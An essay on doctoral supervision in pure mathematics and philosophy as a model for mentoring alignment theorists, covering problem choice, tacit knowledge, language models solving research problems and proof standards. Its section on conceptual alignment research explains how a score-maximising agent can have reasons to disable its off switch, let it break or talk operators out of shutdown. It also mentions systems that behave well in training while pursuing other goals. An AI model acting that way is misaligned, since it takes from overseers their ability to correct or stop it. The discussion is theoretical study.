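# Doctoral supervision in pure mathematics and philosophy as a precedent for mentoring alignment theorists

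## What doctoral supervision does, and why it bears on alignment theory

Doctoral supervision is the guidance that an established academic, the supervisor (or "advisor" in North America), gives a student during the years of original research that lead to a doctorate. In the laboratory sciences, a student with a wrong idea can run an experiment and watch it fail. Students in pure mathematics and philosophy have no experiments to run. They work with definitions, arguments and proofs, and they learn that a line of thought is bad when they spot the flaw or someone else points it out.

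Some research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, is also theoretical. The people who do it, alignment theorists, study questions about agents and goals that no available experiment can settle. Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that alignment is a young field with few experts who can give feedback. Newcomers often enter it through short training programmes instead of doctorates. Mathematicians and philosophers have had much longer to work out how one person can teach another to do research by thinking.

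### Research judgment

A good supervisor passes on the content of a field and also research judgment, which is the ability to choose worthwhile problems, tell sound arguments from unsound ones, and know when to abandon a line of work. A student can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another.

Coursework gives little practice in choosing problems, because the teacher has already chosen them. The algebraic geometer Johan de Jong writes on his Columbia University page for prospective students that doctoral research differs from problem-solving because it takes creativity and "an intuition for the right question", both of which he thinks are hard to learn and to teach. A few times he has suggested three problems to a student, who usually drifted towards one of them. He thinks the initial problem doesn't matter too much, provided the student works hard on it. If he is right, most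 of the choosing happens later, when the student decides which new questions to pursue.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 objections to short position texts, with experts' marks for each, and includes a useful example of how to assess arguments. Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises never entail a moral conclusion. A supposed counterexample goes as follows: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The obvious reply is that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this reply overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, rightly, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes and would be just as true if she were mistaken. A better reply is that the moral claim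 lies in the premise that all her beliefs are true, since the argument needs that premise to imply that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. That reply earned 0.95, 1 and 1. Both replies conclude that the argument fails, so a reader who looked only at the conclusion could not tell the good reply from the bad one. The mistake is easy to make, and Claude Opus 4, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025, gave the bad reply 0.9 for strength.

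Knowing when to stop is harder to illustrate, because abandoned work seldom leaves a record, but one famous case survives in family letters. The Hungarian mathematician Farkas Bolyai spent years trying to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from the other axioms of geometry, and in 1820 he begged his son János, whom he had taught, to leave the subject alone. János gave up on the proof, which later mathematicians showed to be impossible, but he kept working on the subject and developed a geometry in which the postulate is false. Farkas was right that János should stop seeking a proof but wrong that he should leave the subject, and it is doubtful that any rule would have helped him see the difference at the time.

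### The stages of a doctorate

In North America a doctorate begins with courses. The mathematics department at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) requires its students to pass qualifying examinations on graduate-level material before their third year begins. Meanwhile, they attend research seminars. The department tells them that it is normal to follow only the first few minutes of a talk, and that the point at this stage is to meet people and get a rough sense of which objects matter in a field.

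Students then look for a supervisor, typically in years two and three, and must find one by the end of year four. They do this mainly through reading courses, in which a student works through a topic under a professor and both find out whether they get on. Research projects often grow out of these courses. UCSD warns that the change from learning material in sequence to working in an uncertain, nonlinear way can be difficult. It advises students to write down whatever they work out, partly because doing so exposes faults in an argument early. After a further milestone, "advancing to candidacy", students work mainly on the thesis.

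Philosophy doctorates in North America follow the same outline as mathematics doctorates, but students write essays instead of solving problem sets, often have to show competence in formal logic, and in many departments submit qualifying papers rather than take exams. Before starting the thesis, they usually defend a prospectus, a plan of what they intend to argue.

In both subjects, supervision centres on a regular meeting, often every week or two, though practice varies a great deal. A mathematics student explains at the board what worked and where the attempt broke down, while a philosophy student more often sends pages in advance and gets objections back. The mathematics student must largely settle an open question, the thesis problem, and writes a thesis of new theorems with their proofs. The philosophy student defends a position, either in one book-length argument or in several linked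 papers, and nobody expects this to close the question.

British doctorates are shorter and start later in a student's education. Most students arrive with a master's degree or a four-year first degree, apply to work with a particular supervisor, and begin research almost at once. They have a formal review after about a year instead of qualifying examinations. Some programmes now add a taught first year. British students therefore commit to a supervisor before seeing much of how that person works, while students in San Diego can try out several.

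The final examination also differs. In North America, a committee that normally includes the supervisor reads the thesis and questions the candidate at a defence, which is often open to the public. In Britain, two examiners, neither of them the supervisor and at least one from another university, question the candidate in a private oral examination called the viva. These examiners can pass the thesis, demand corrections or send it back for substantial rewriting. British candidates therefore have to persuade someone who had no part in producing the thesis, while North American supervisors normally help to judge work they helped to shape.

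### Conceptual alignment research

Conceptual alignment research uses definitions, arguments and proofs to work out how to make AI systems pursue intended goals. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) distinguished it from applied research, which tests ideas experimentally and adapts existing machine learning. He thought the field needed both, but observed that applied work could draw on skills that universities teach, such as programming and data science, while conceptual work depended on the few newcomers who had struggled long enough with the posts on one internet forum.

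Alignment theorists ask, for example, what it would mean for an artificial agent to accept correction from the people who run it. The simplest form of correction is an off switch. Suppose the agent acts to maximise its expected score, and it scores 10 if it finishes its task and 0 if its operators switch it off. If they are about to press the switch, the agent gains 10 points by disabling it, so it has a reason to do so. The designers might respond by giving the agent *c* points whenever the operators switch it off. If *c* is below 10, the agent still has a reason to resist, and if *c* is above 10, it has a reason to get itself switched off. If *c* is exactly 10, it gains nothing either way, and the conflict seems to be gone.

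It is unclear whether that agent accepts correction. It does not fight the switch, but it has no reason to keep the switch working, and it will let the switch break if repairs would lower its score by even one point. Accepting correction may require the agent to report a broken switch. It may also rule out talking the operators out of pressing the switch, in which case someone has to explain how honest advice ("you are about to lose a day's work") differs from manipulation.

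Experiments are of limited help here. Researchers can give a present-day system a simulated task, announce a shutdown and count how often the system interferes. The count is useful, but they must first decide what counts as interference, which is a large part of what they wanted to know. The question also matters most for systems more capable than those available for testing, and the more capable systems may behave differently once they have more options. Carlsmith calls research conceptual to the extent that experiments cannot help people evaluate it before they need to. On this account, what counts as conceptual can change over time. Earlier speculation about systems that behave well in training while pursuing other goals, for example, has become partly testable as systems have improved.

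His use of the term is narrower in one respect. He counts mathematics as normal science because it has strong methods of evaluation, and he reserves "conceptual" for work that people can only think and argue about. His examples of conceptual work still include attempts to formalise agency and reasoning under logical uncertainty (uncertainty about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out), and such work contains theorems. This makes sense because a theorem can be correct even if the formalism doesn't capture the thing of interest.

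The distinction between conceptual work and experimental science is also blurred. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual progress, and gave the example of looking up how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and finding very different numbers. That seems right, and it makes the difference one of degree, though the neuroscientist can still go back and measure the time.

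### Tacit knowledge

The best-known argument that research judgment cannot be reduced to rules, which a handbook could teach in place of a supervisor, comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Tacit knowledge, in his sense, is know-how that people use reliably but cannot fully put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) starts with cycling and swimming, which people do well with no idea, or a wrong one, of how they keep their balance or stay afloat. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) notes that a cyclist moving at speed *v* and tilting at an angle of imbalance α must steer into a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/α, and nobody learns to ride by memorising that rule.

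Polanyi extends the point from bodily skills to trained perception. Medical students read about the symptoms of diseases in textbooks, but this is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside, and they struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. A teacher can show examples and correct mistakes, but in his view the pupil has to discover the rest and, like the teacher, cannot state it afterwards.

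Polanyi's claim about research is bolder. He writes that no rules account for how a good idea for starting an inquiry comes about, and that no firm rules exist for verifying or refuting a proposed solution. That covers two of the three parts of research judgment. He cites an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary in which people saw nonsense syllables, some followed by an electric shock, and came to anticipate the shock without being able to identify which syllables preceded it. This shows that people can learn a pattern they cannot report, at least in perception. Polanyi extends the finding to discovery only by analogy, which he defends by maintaining that the passage from perception to discovery is unbroken. He also had natural science in mind, whereas mathematics has much firmer rules for verifying a finished proof, if not for finding one.

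Polanyi openly accepted what the analogy implies for teaching. In a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, he describes an apprentice who watches a master and unconsciously picks up the rules of the art, including rules the master does not know. To learn this way, the apprentice must to that extent trust the master uncritically. But an apprentice who copies without analysing will copy bad habits along with good ones, and neither the apprentice nor the master can say which are which.

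### When expert intuition deserves trust

Two psychologists supplied a test for telling skill from mere habit. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), had expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong, and Gary Klein had studied people whose intuitions are good, such as the commanders of fire crews. They found that they mostly agreed, and they named two conditions for skilled intuition:

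- The environment must have stable regularities, so that the cues a person can pick up are reliably connected with what happens next.
- The person must have had enough chance to learn those regularities, through long practice with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could detect dangerous infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Stock-picking lacks the necessary regularity, because the price of a share already reflects any public information that would predict it. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding lack the practice, because although the building obeys physical laws, they have never had the chance to learn how such a fire behaves. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician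 who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid and felt their tongues to check. His hunches kept coming true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was spreading the disease himself.

Confidence in an intuition does not show that the two conditions are met. People feel confident when their information is coherent, even if it is poor, and they cannot tell from an intuition itself where it came from. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment it concerns and by the person's history of learning in that environment. This makes choosing a mentor difficult, because a history of learning is harder to see than confidence.

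They also report an earlier review by James Shanteau, who sorted occupations by whether experienced people in them perform well. Mathematicians are on the favourable list, with chess masters and livestock judges; stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges are on the other. Philosophers are on neither, though experimenters have since tested their intuitions directly. Even a place on the favourable list is limited reassurance, because experts tend to be skilled at only some parts of their work. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. A mathematician who senses that a lemma is false may find a counterexample within a day, but learns late, and only a handful of times in a career, whether a whole research programme was worth ten years.

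### Checking a proof and surviving objections

Mathematics and philosophy each have a substitute for experiment, and the two give different feedback. A proof is a chain of steps from stated assumptions to a conclusion, and a competent reader can check whether each step follows. If one doesn't, the reader can point to it, and the author will usually agree. Carlsmith observes that people have historically done decently well at judging whether mathematics is correct, even without proof-checking software.

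A philosophical thesis can rarely be checked this way. Critics look for counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and the author answers them, revises the thesis or gives it up. Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual when nobody has access to the true answer or to an accepted method for reaching it, but people can make progress by debating arguments. They hold that an argument is easier to evaluate than the conclusion it bears on, and easier still in the context of what others have already said. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. Bob may object that people's moral reactions in trolley cases, where saving several lives means killing one person, depend on more than consequences. Or he may object that the theory breaks down when the amounts of welfare are infinite. The infinity objection is hard to dispute, but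 it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice restricts her claim to finite cases. The trolley objection challenges a more central part of her view, but it will always rest on an appeal to intuition. People can agree on these assessments of the objections and still disagree about utilitarianism.

The evidence for that thesis is modest. Cooper and colleagues admit that it is hard to justify theoretically. They note that few large philosophical debates have closed, even though both sides often recognise the same arguments as important. Their raters discuss large differences in marks and sometimes revise them, but some subjectivity remains. The feedback also comes only from other people's judgment, never from the answer itself. A thesis that has survived every objection so far may fall to the next one, or may have survived because its critics share its author's blind spots.

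Conceptual alignment research needs both procedures, sometimes on the same page. In the off-switch example, anyone can verify in a minute that a compensation of exactly 10 leaves the agent with nothing to gain from resisting. Objections are needed to test whether such an agent is what people wanted when they asked for one that accepts correction, and the broken switch is already a fairly good objection.

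## How mathematics supervisors find and hand over thesis problems

A doctoral student in pure mathematics needs an open question that is hard enough to earn a degree and easy enough to settle within a few years. Beginners can rarely find one alone, because they don't yet know what has been proved or which methods are likely to work. The supervisor usually finds the question, or at least points to an area where the student should look. In 2026 language models began to solve the kind of problems supervisors give beginners, which has made the supervisor's job harder.

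### The stock of problems

Many thesis problems are left over from the supervisor's own research. A mathematician who proves a theorem about surfaces will wonder whether it also holds in higher dimensions, whether one of the assumptions is unnecessary, and whether the numerical bound could be smaller. Nobody has time to pursue them all. Other problems come from colleagues, from talks, and from papers that list questions left open.

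In *Notes for prospective PhD advisees*, the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya (2018) calls matching students with problems "a complicated and difficult art". He keeps a web page of questions in the few areas he concentrates on, and will discuss with a student whether one might suit them. He also urges students to ask other mathematicians for problems. He can supervise work on such problems because he knows a little about many topics, and several of his students have worked on them.

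### Judging how hard a problem is

A student can lose years to a bad estimate of a problem's difficulty. In 2015, researchers in mathematics education reported how 13 tenured pure mathematicians, all men, choose problems for themselves. They interviewed each man at his workplace, usually for 30 to 60 minutes, and drew their categories from the transcripts. They hadn't set out to study the choice of problems, but when they asked the first four men how a mathematician starts work on a problem, all four changed the subject to how he finds one. The researchers then added a question about it.

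The mathematicians looked for three things in a problem. It should interest them personally. It should be of the right difficulty, which usually meant that it grew out of earlier work or suited a method they already had. And other mathematicians should care about the answer, a concern that came up in every interview. Most gave little weight to funding, applications or their managers' wishes. One said that most problems are hopelessly hard and many of the rest are dull, which leaves "a tiny slice" that is both interesting and within reach.

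The sample is small, and people may describe their choices as more orderly than they were. Still, one mathematician's answer helps explain why students need supervisors. He said that he could tell much faster than 20 years earlier whether he had a chance with a problem, and that he had a better feeling for it. He has had some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, because he finds out when a problem he has taken on turns out to be trivial or impossible. He gets much less feedback on the problems he passes over, since he may never learn that he wrongly dismissed one as too hard unless someone else solves it.

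Difficulty also depends on what the solver has read. For *First Proof Second Batch*, a test of AI systems, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten results that mathematicians had proved but not published, and asked the contributors to estimate in advance how hard each was. The geometer Richard Schwartz had recently settled a conjecture about paper Möbius bands, and he contributed a variant of it. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might work for years. Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński had needed several days to find the example that answered their question in computability theory, but a referee thought an expert who knew two particular bodies of work could find it in a few hours. So a supervisor has to estimate how hard a problem will be for a particular student,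 given what that student will have read.

### Reading and the handover

Kedlaya chooses background reading to fit both the student's preparation and the problem he has in mind. Undergraduates learn a theory's prerequisites first, but research students often have to use a piece of mathematics before learning what it rests on. Kedlaya found this switch difficult as a student. De Jong thinks part of being a graduate student is getting over the fear of starting on something one doesn't really understand because somebody says it could be interesting.

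Warm-up questions make the start less frightening. A supervisor might ask for the two-dimensional case of a conjecture, or for the answer under an extra assumption that removes the worst difficulty. Established mathematicians do the same for themselves. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent the summer of 2020 on the Neumann–Zagier conjecture and obtained only a special case. They returned to it for a few weeks in the autumn of 2023 and realised they could prove a stronger result. A doctoral student usually can't set a problem aside for three years, so the special case has to be worth something on its own.

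Supervisors disagree about how much they should help students choose a problem. Kedlaya reports that the number theorist Hendrik Lenstra says he can no more suggest problems to his students than tell them whom to marry. De Jong would be delighted if a student arrived with a problem, but he has sometimes offered a short list. Kedlaya, a former student of de Jong's, intervenes more, because in his experience relatively few students find a problem without help.

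A good argument for Lenstra's policy is that choosing problems is part of research judgment, and students whose supervisor does all the choosing get no practice at it. But a student who spends two years on a hopeless question may learn little from the work. These accounts can't show which students do better later, and a supervisor who refuses to suggest problems may attract students who would have found their own anyway. A list like de Jong's gives a student some practice in choosing with much less risk, although the supervisor has already done the hardest part by deciding what goes on the list.

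### Meetings and changes of problem

Once a student has a problem, the supervisor's main job is to judge whether the work is progressing. Kedlaya tries to meet his students about once a week, though he travels often, and he holds both himself and the student responsible for meeting often enough. Most weeks the student has no new theorem, and the useful news is usually how an attempt failed, because an argument that keeps failing at the same step may point to a missing idea or a counterexample.

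Being stuck is normal in mathematics, but the 13 mathematicians in the 2015 interviews described it as frustrating and dangerous, although some writers on mathematics education call it an honourable state from which people learn. The mathematicians tried to avoid it, and most kept several problems going so that they could make progress on one while waiting for an idea about another. Kedlaya recommends that students do this too, and doesn't mind if some of the work never goes into the thesis.

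If a problem proves too hard, the supervisor can often narrow it. The student may add an assumption, prove a weaker bound, or write up the special cases and explain why the general one is difficult. It is more of a shock when somebody else publishes the answer. A student with a different method may still have a thesis, particularly if the method also works on a related question. Otherwise the student needs a new problem, but can still use the reading and techniques from the old one.

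The answer to a proposed thesis problem is sometimes already in print. When Abouzaid and colleagues were choosing problems for their test, they tried the candidates on several language models and dropped two that experts had offered as suitable. A model immediately reduced one to a published result, and a model's search found a reference from which the answer to the other followed quickly. Supervisors can now run the same check in an afternoon before handing over a problem, which should spare some students from discovering later that theirs was already solved.

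### The student's own first question

By the end of a doctorate, students should be asking questions as well as answering them. Their first good question usually comes from the thesis. They may have proved something under an assumption that looks unnecessary, or have a method they could try elsewhere. One of the 13 mathematicians said that all his work since his doctorate was connected. A new tool had appeared while he was a student, he was in the right place to learn it, and it has been his main tool ever since.

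His career complicates de Jong's view that the initial problem doesn't matter too much. The particular question may not matter, since students move on from it, but the methods they learn while working on it may stay with them for decades. The supervisor often chooses those methods by choosing the problem.

Students also have to learn what other mathematicians will care about. Another of the 13 recalled that his supervisor had told him several times to think about what interests others in the field, because results are hard to understand and nobody will spend time on one that doesn't interest them. Following that advice takes knowledge of a community that a newcomer has barely met. The advice can also lead students to crowd into fashionable topics.

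### Why supervisors give problems away

Supervisors in pure mathematics give students problems that they would often otherwise solve and publish themselves, according to the American Mathematical Society's *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015). Joint publication of thesis work is uncommon, even when the supervisor has contributed a lot. In laboratory sciences, by contrast, a doctoral student often works on the supervisor's project, and the supervisor's name goes on the resulting papers. Guiding a mathematics student takes a great deal of work and doesn't necessarily advance the supervisor's own research.

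This is riskiest for young academics, because North American universities look closely at publications when they decide, after some years, whether to give a junior professor tenure, a permanent post. The AMS found that at most 3% of the supervisors of people who received mathematics doctorates between mid-2003 and mid-2004 were untenured, although untenured staff made up 16% of the tenured and tenure-eligible faculty in doctoral departments.

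The AMS wrote the statement partly for scholars from other disciplines, who might otherwise hold a young mathematician's lack of doctoral students against them. Its explanation is plausible, but the figures could have other causes. Students may prefer well-known supervisors. A doctorate also takes years, so some supervisors who took on a student before tenure will have had tenure by the time the student graduated. The figures are also more than 20 years old.

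Supervisors do not always make a sacrifice when they hand over a thesis problem. One of the 13 interviewees said that when a project needed a skill he lacked, he would talk to someone who had it, or "boss a PhD-student around to do it". Supervisors also lose little by giving away a problem they would never have got round to. Even so, the custom means that most students get their first problem from someone with a secure job and a long list of unfinished questions.

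### ChatGPT and a problem for beginners

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, has long found good first problems for students in his own field, combinatorics. Authors there often define a new quantity and ask many questions about it. They can't spend a week or two on each, so some of the questions are probably not very hard. Gowers calls these "gentle" problems. A new student who answers one has solved an officially open problem, and finds this hugely encouraging.

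In his blog post *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) described what happened when he gave a language model some questions of this kind, taken from a paper by Melvyn Nathanson about adding whole numbers.

Adding any two of the numbers 0, 1 and 2, or one of them to itself, gives five different sums: 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The numbers 0, 1 and 3 give six: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. In general, a set of *k* whole numbers has at least 2*k* − 1 different sums and at most *k*(*k* + 1)/2, and for every count in between, some set has exactly that many. Nathanson had shown that such a set always exists among the numbers from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1. He asked whether a smaller limit would do.

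After 17 minutes, ChatGPT produced a construction in which the limit grows only in proportion to *k*². When *k* is 20, *k*² is 400, while Nathanson's limit is 1,048,575. No construction can improve on quadratic growth, except by a constant factor, because a set with about *k*²/2 different sums must contain numbers as large as about *k*²/4. Sums of smaller numbers couldn't take that many different values.

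A set of evenly spaced numbers has very few different sums, while a Sidon set, in which no two pairs have the same sum, has as many as possible. Combining the two kinds in different proportions, with one extra number for fine adjustment, gives every count in between. Nathanson expressed his argument differently, but Gowers thinks it amounts to doing this with powers of 2 as the Sidon set. ChatGPT replaced the powers of 2, which grow very fast, with a well-known kind of Sidon set that grows much more slowly. The replacement is obvious once Nathanson's argument is described in these terms, but Gowers finds it very hard to say whether ChatGPT got there that way.

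Gowers then asked about a close variant, in which no number may be added to itself, and ChatGPT solved that too. Next he asked about sums of *h* numbers for any fixed *h*. A supervisor might lead a student through the same sequence. The general case is much harder, but Isaac Rajagopal, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had already made progress on it in a summer programme for undergraduates. His constructions used numbers that grow exponentially with *k*. ChatGPT first made what Rajagopal considers a routine improvement. When Gowers pressed it to go further, it reduced the limit on their size to a fixed power of *k*. The two steps took just under two hours in total, including the write-ups.

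Rajagopal explained the main idea in a guest section of the post. He had built his sets partly from sequences such as 1, 4, 16, 64, in which each number is four times the one before. If the set also contains 0, then 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0, so two different choices of four numbers have the same sum. His proof relied on having a few such coincidences that he could count exactly, but repeated multiplication by four soon makes the numbers enormous. ChatGPT instead began with a set of much smaller numbers whose short sums never coincide, then added four times each number to the set. Each original number *u* now gives one coincidence, *u* + *u* + *u* + *u* = 4*u* + 0 + 0 + 0, and the multiplication stops after one step. The new set has about half as many coincidences as the old one, but they follow a similar pattern, and most of Rajagopal's proof still works.

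Rajagopal thought the result was almost certainly correct and that the idea was, as far as he could tell, completely original. He would have been very proud to find it after a week or two. Plenty of work remains. For sums of three numbers, his calculation from ChatGPT's construction gives an upper bound of order *k*²⁷⁰, while the only lower bound he mentions is around *k*³.

Gowers thought the work would make a perfectly reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis in combinatorics, though not an amazing one, because it leaned heavily on Rajagopal's ideas. Gowers says his own mathematical input was zero, but Rajagopal did contribute to the mathematics. He writes that he asked ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether sets of smaller numbers could replace his sequences. Rajagopal didn't know the answer, but he had identified the obstacle and turned it into a precise question, as a good supervisor would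 for a student.

Gowers concluded that training beginners, always hard, has become harder. If a model can solve gentle problems, a supervisor can no longer use them to start a student off. Newcomers will have to prove something that language models can't, whereas previously it was enough to prove something new that somebody found interesting.

Gowers qualified this in two ways. First, students can use language models too, so their task is to achieve with a model what the model could not do alone. Second, combinatorics may be unusual, because people in the field tend to start from a definite question. Mathematicians in other areas often start from a set of ideas and see where it leads, which requires telling interesting observations from dull ones. Gowers didn't know how well models would do at that.

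### The First Proof tests

*First Proof* (2026) covers more of mathematics than the few related questions Gowers tried, which came from a single paper. In February a team of 11 mathematicians published ten questions from their own unpublished research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. The questions were lemmas, smaller results that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger theorem. Howlett's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (2026) reports that the best public models proved two of the ten in the team's own trials. An unreleased OpenAI model appeared to get five, and a Google DeepMind system six, although experts disagreed about one of those. Together, AI systems solved about eight of the problems at least in part.

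It was hard to tell how much of this the systems had done alone. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked for clearer proofs after hearing from experts, and picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI withdrew its claim to a sixth problem after others found fault with the proof. The organisers also found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard University's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*.

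For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves and allowed no human help. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university teams' programs, which call public models repeatedly. Thirty experts refereed the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. Abouzaid and colleagues report that seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. Two more received a solution that might be repairable with substantial work. The organisers had already tried all ten problems on several public models, with a 30-minute limit, and the models had solved none. The problems were therefore probably harder for AI than an unscreened selection.

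The contributors estimated how long their proofs took, so human effort can be compared with the systems' results. Larry Guth, a mathematician at MIT, proved his proposition in metric geometry as a postdoctoral researcher, spending a third of his working time on it for about two weeks. No system made substantial progress on it. Three specialists in random processes needed four to five weeks, and the right mix of expertise, to prove that a certain random equation has at most one steady state. One system solved that problem by a new route that impressed the referees. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but a supervisor who judged difficulty by how long a human took would have misjudged how hard both problems were for the systems.

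Resemblance to published work seems a better guide. Three systems solved Schwartz's problem, all by translating his published proof into the new setting. Several of the solutions reused his terminology and labels without citing him. The referees also noticed that systems tended to write out the routine steps in detail and treat the hardest ones briefly, sometimes with a remark that the claim followed from "standard arguments". An experienced mathematician knows to check the hardest steps first, but a beginner working with a model, as Gowers suggests, might not recognise which steps those are.

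Both rounds tested only proofs, and the contributors had already decided that their questions were worth asking. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions at least as important as proving results, but they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can do so.

### What is left for a beginner to do

Some mathematicians are much less worried. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Howlett in March that he expects to be doing the best work of his life in five years, because he will have amazing tools. In an essay, he imagined mathematicians finding a library that contains every possible proof. They could prove nothing new, but he thinks they would be thrilled and start reading at once, because their job is to understand things. This is a good answer to the fear that mathematics will lose its point, but it helps supervisors less.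 Litt already knows how to read a hard proof and what to ask about it, and he learned to do research when beginners still had easier problems to solve.

Another reassurance is that the systems mostly rework what people already know. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay from August 2026, sorts AI's recent successes into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. By then OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems. Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that he had not necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime. He guessed that models do best where it helps to try many ideas, not necessarily novel ones, until one works. He thought that humans were, for the moment, better at arguments that require digging deeper and deeper into a problem, and he expected his remarks to become outdated quickly.

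If he is right, the mathematics left for humans is the part that takes the most experience, which is awkward for beginners. A gentle problem can usually be solved with a known technique that nobody has yet tried on it, and models are good at such problems.

One way round this is to work with a model from the start. Nature (2026) reported that in April 2026 Liam Price, who had not yet been to university and had no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve one of Paul Erdős's problems with a strategy that surprised specialists. His success shows that a newcomer can now obtain a new theorem without a doctorate, though not how much the newcomer learns by doing so.

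Supervisors could also go on setting gentle problems and ask students not to use the models. The best reason for doing so comes from Gowers, who thinks that people who solve hard problems gain an insight into problem-solving that they can't get from reading other people's solutions, and that this will make them better at using AI. His argument also applies to problems that have already been solved. Students working on those would get the practice, though they would lose the thrill of being first and would still need something original for the thesis. They would also need a supervisor who can tell them, without looking up the answer, whether they are on the right track.

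## How students learn what counts as a proof

A student who has an answer to a thesis problem still has to write it so that other mathematicians will believe it. Mathematicians accept some arguments that leave out most of the logical steps and reject others that leave out only one. No rulebook sets out their standard of proof, which is how much detail and certainty they require of an argument. Students learn it mainly from how other people react to their attempts.

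### What a written proof leaves out

In a formal derivation, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules, so a computer can check it. Mathematicians almost never write this way, because even simple results would run to many pages.

A textbook might argue as follows that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7, 11 and 19 do. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, and list them. Let *N* be one less than four times their product. Since *N* leaves remainder 3, it clearly has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3. But *N* is one less than a multiple of every prime on the list, so none of them divides it, and the list must have missed one.

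The word "clearly" replaces a step that needs proof. *N* is odd, so each of its prime factors leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4. If they all left remainder 1, so would their product *N*, because (4*a* + 1)(4*b* + 1) = 4(4*ab* + *a* + *b*) + 1. But *N* leaves remainder 3, so at least one of its prime factors must also leave remainder 3.

The same argument fails for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. Here *N* is formed by adding 1 at the end instead of subtracting it, so *N* leaves remainder 1. The false step is the claim that *N* therefore clearly has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1. If the list contains only 5, then *N* is 21, which is 3 × 7, and both of those leave remainder 3. There are also infinitely many primes that leave remainder 1, but the proof needs a different idea.

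### Learning which steps to leave out

When a student writes that a number *N* leaving remainder 3 on division by 4 "clearly" has a prime factor that does the same, the supervisor can ask why. A student who replies that numbers leaving remainder 1 have a product leaving remainder 1 understands the step and can probably go on leaving it out. A student who replies that every number has the same remainder as one of its prime factors has reached a true statement for a bad reason. The supervisor can expose the mistake by asking about 21, which leaves remainder 1 although its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. After enough of these exchanges, students start to ask themselves why before anyone else does.

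Students learn another part of the standard by writing drafts. Beginners often spell out routine algebra and hurry past the step that took them a month, so supervisors cut the algebra and ask for more detail on the harder step. The journal referee who later reads the paper hasn't heard the conversations behind it and can't interrupt. A misunderstanding may delay the paper by months, so students learn to answer likely questions in advance.

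The geometer William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), recalled that when he started as a graduate student at Berkeley he didn't really understand what a proof was. He caught on by going to seminars, reading papers and talking to other students. Each field had theorems that people could use without proving them, including some with no known written source. Thurston was suspicious at first, but when he asked, people could explain the proof or send him to someone who could. He also found published theorems that people in the field knew to be false, so a student could not learn which results to trust from the library alone.

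Thurston concluded that mathematical knowledge is held mainly in the minds and relationships of the people working on a topic, and that documents play a supporting role. He thought papers in more algebraic subjects came closer to recording how people think. He wrote that one person can often explain a significant new proof to another in the same subfield in minutes, while a talk on it takes an hour and the paper may take days to read. In conversation people draw, gesture and focus on whatever the listener finds difficult, which is a good reason for supervisors to meet students in person.

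The right amount of detail also depends on the audience. At a workshop at Bowdoin College in 1980, Thurston presented a proof that drew on several fields. He could explain some parts to the topologists in two minutes, but the analysts would have needed an hour's lecture. The reverse was true of other parts. A student therefore needs to know who a proof is for before deciding how much detail to include.

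### Experiments on checking proofs

Philosophers and education researchers long assumed that mathematicians agree about which arguments are valid. In 2003 Annie and John Selden gave eight undergraduates four short arguments in number theory and found that, without help, the students did no better than chance at judging their validity. The Seldens contrasted the students' results with the "remarkably uniform agreement" of mathematicians, whom they hadn't tested.

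In a 2008 study, Keith Weber asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged arguments that included the Seldens' four. All eight agreed on two of the four, one dissented on another, and two dissented on the last. When a step wasn't obvious, the mathematicians sometimes tried a few examples or accepted an informal reason instead of working out a deduction. Trying examples is less rigorous, but the first example would have exposed the false argument about remainder 1.

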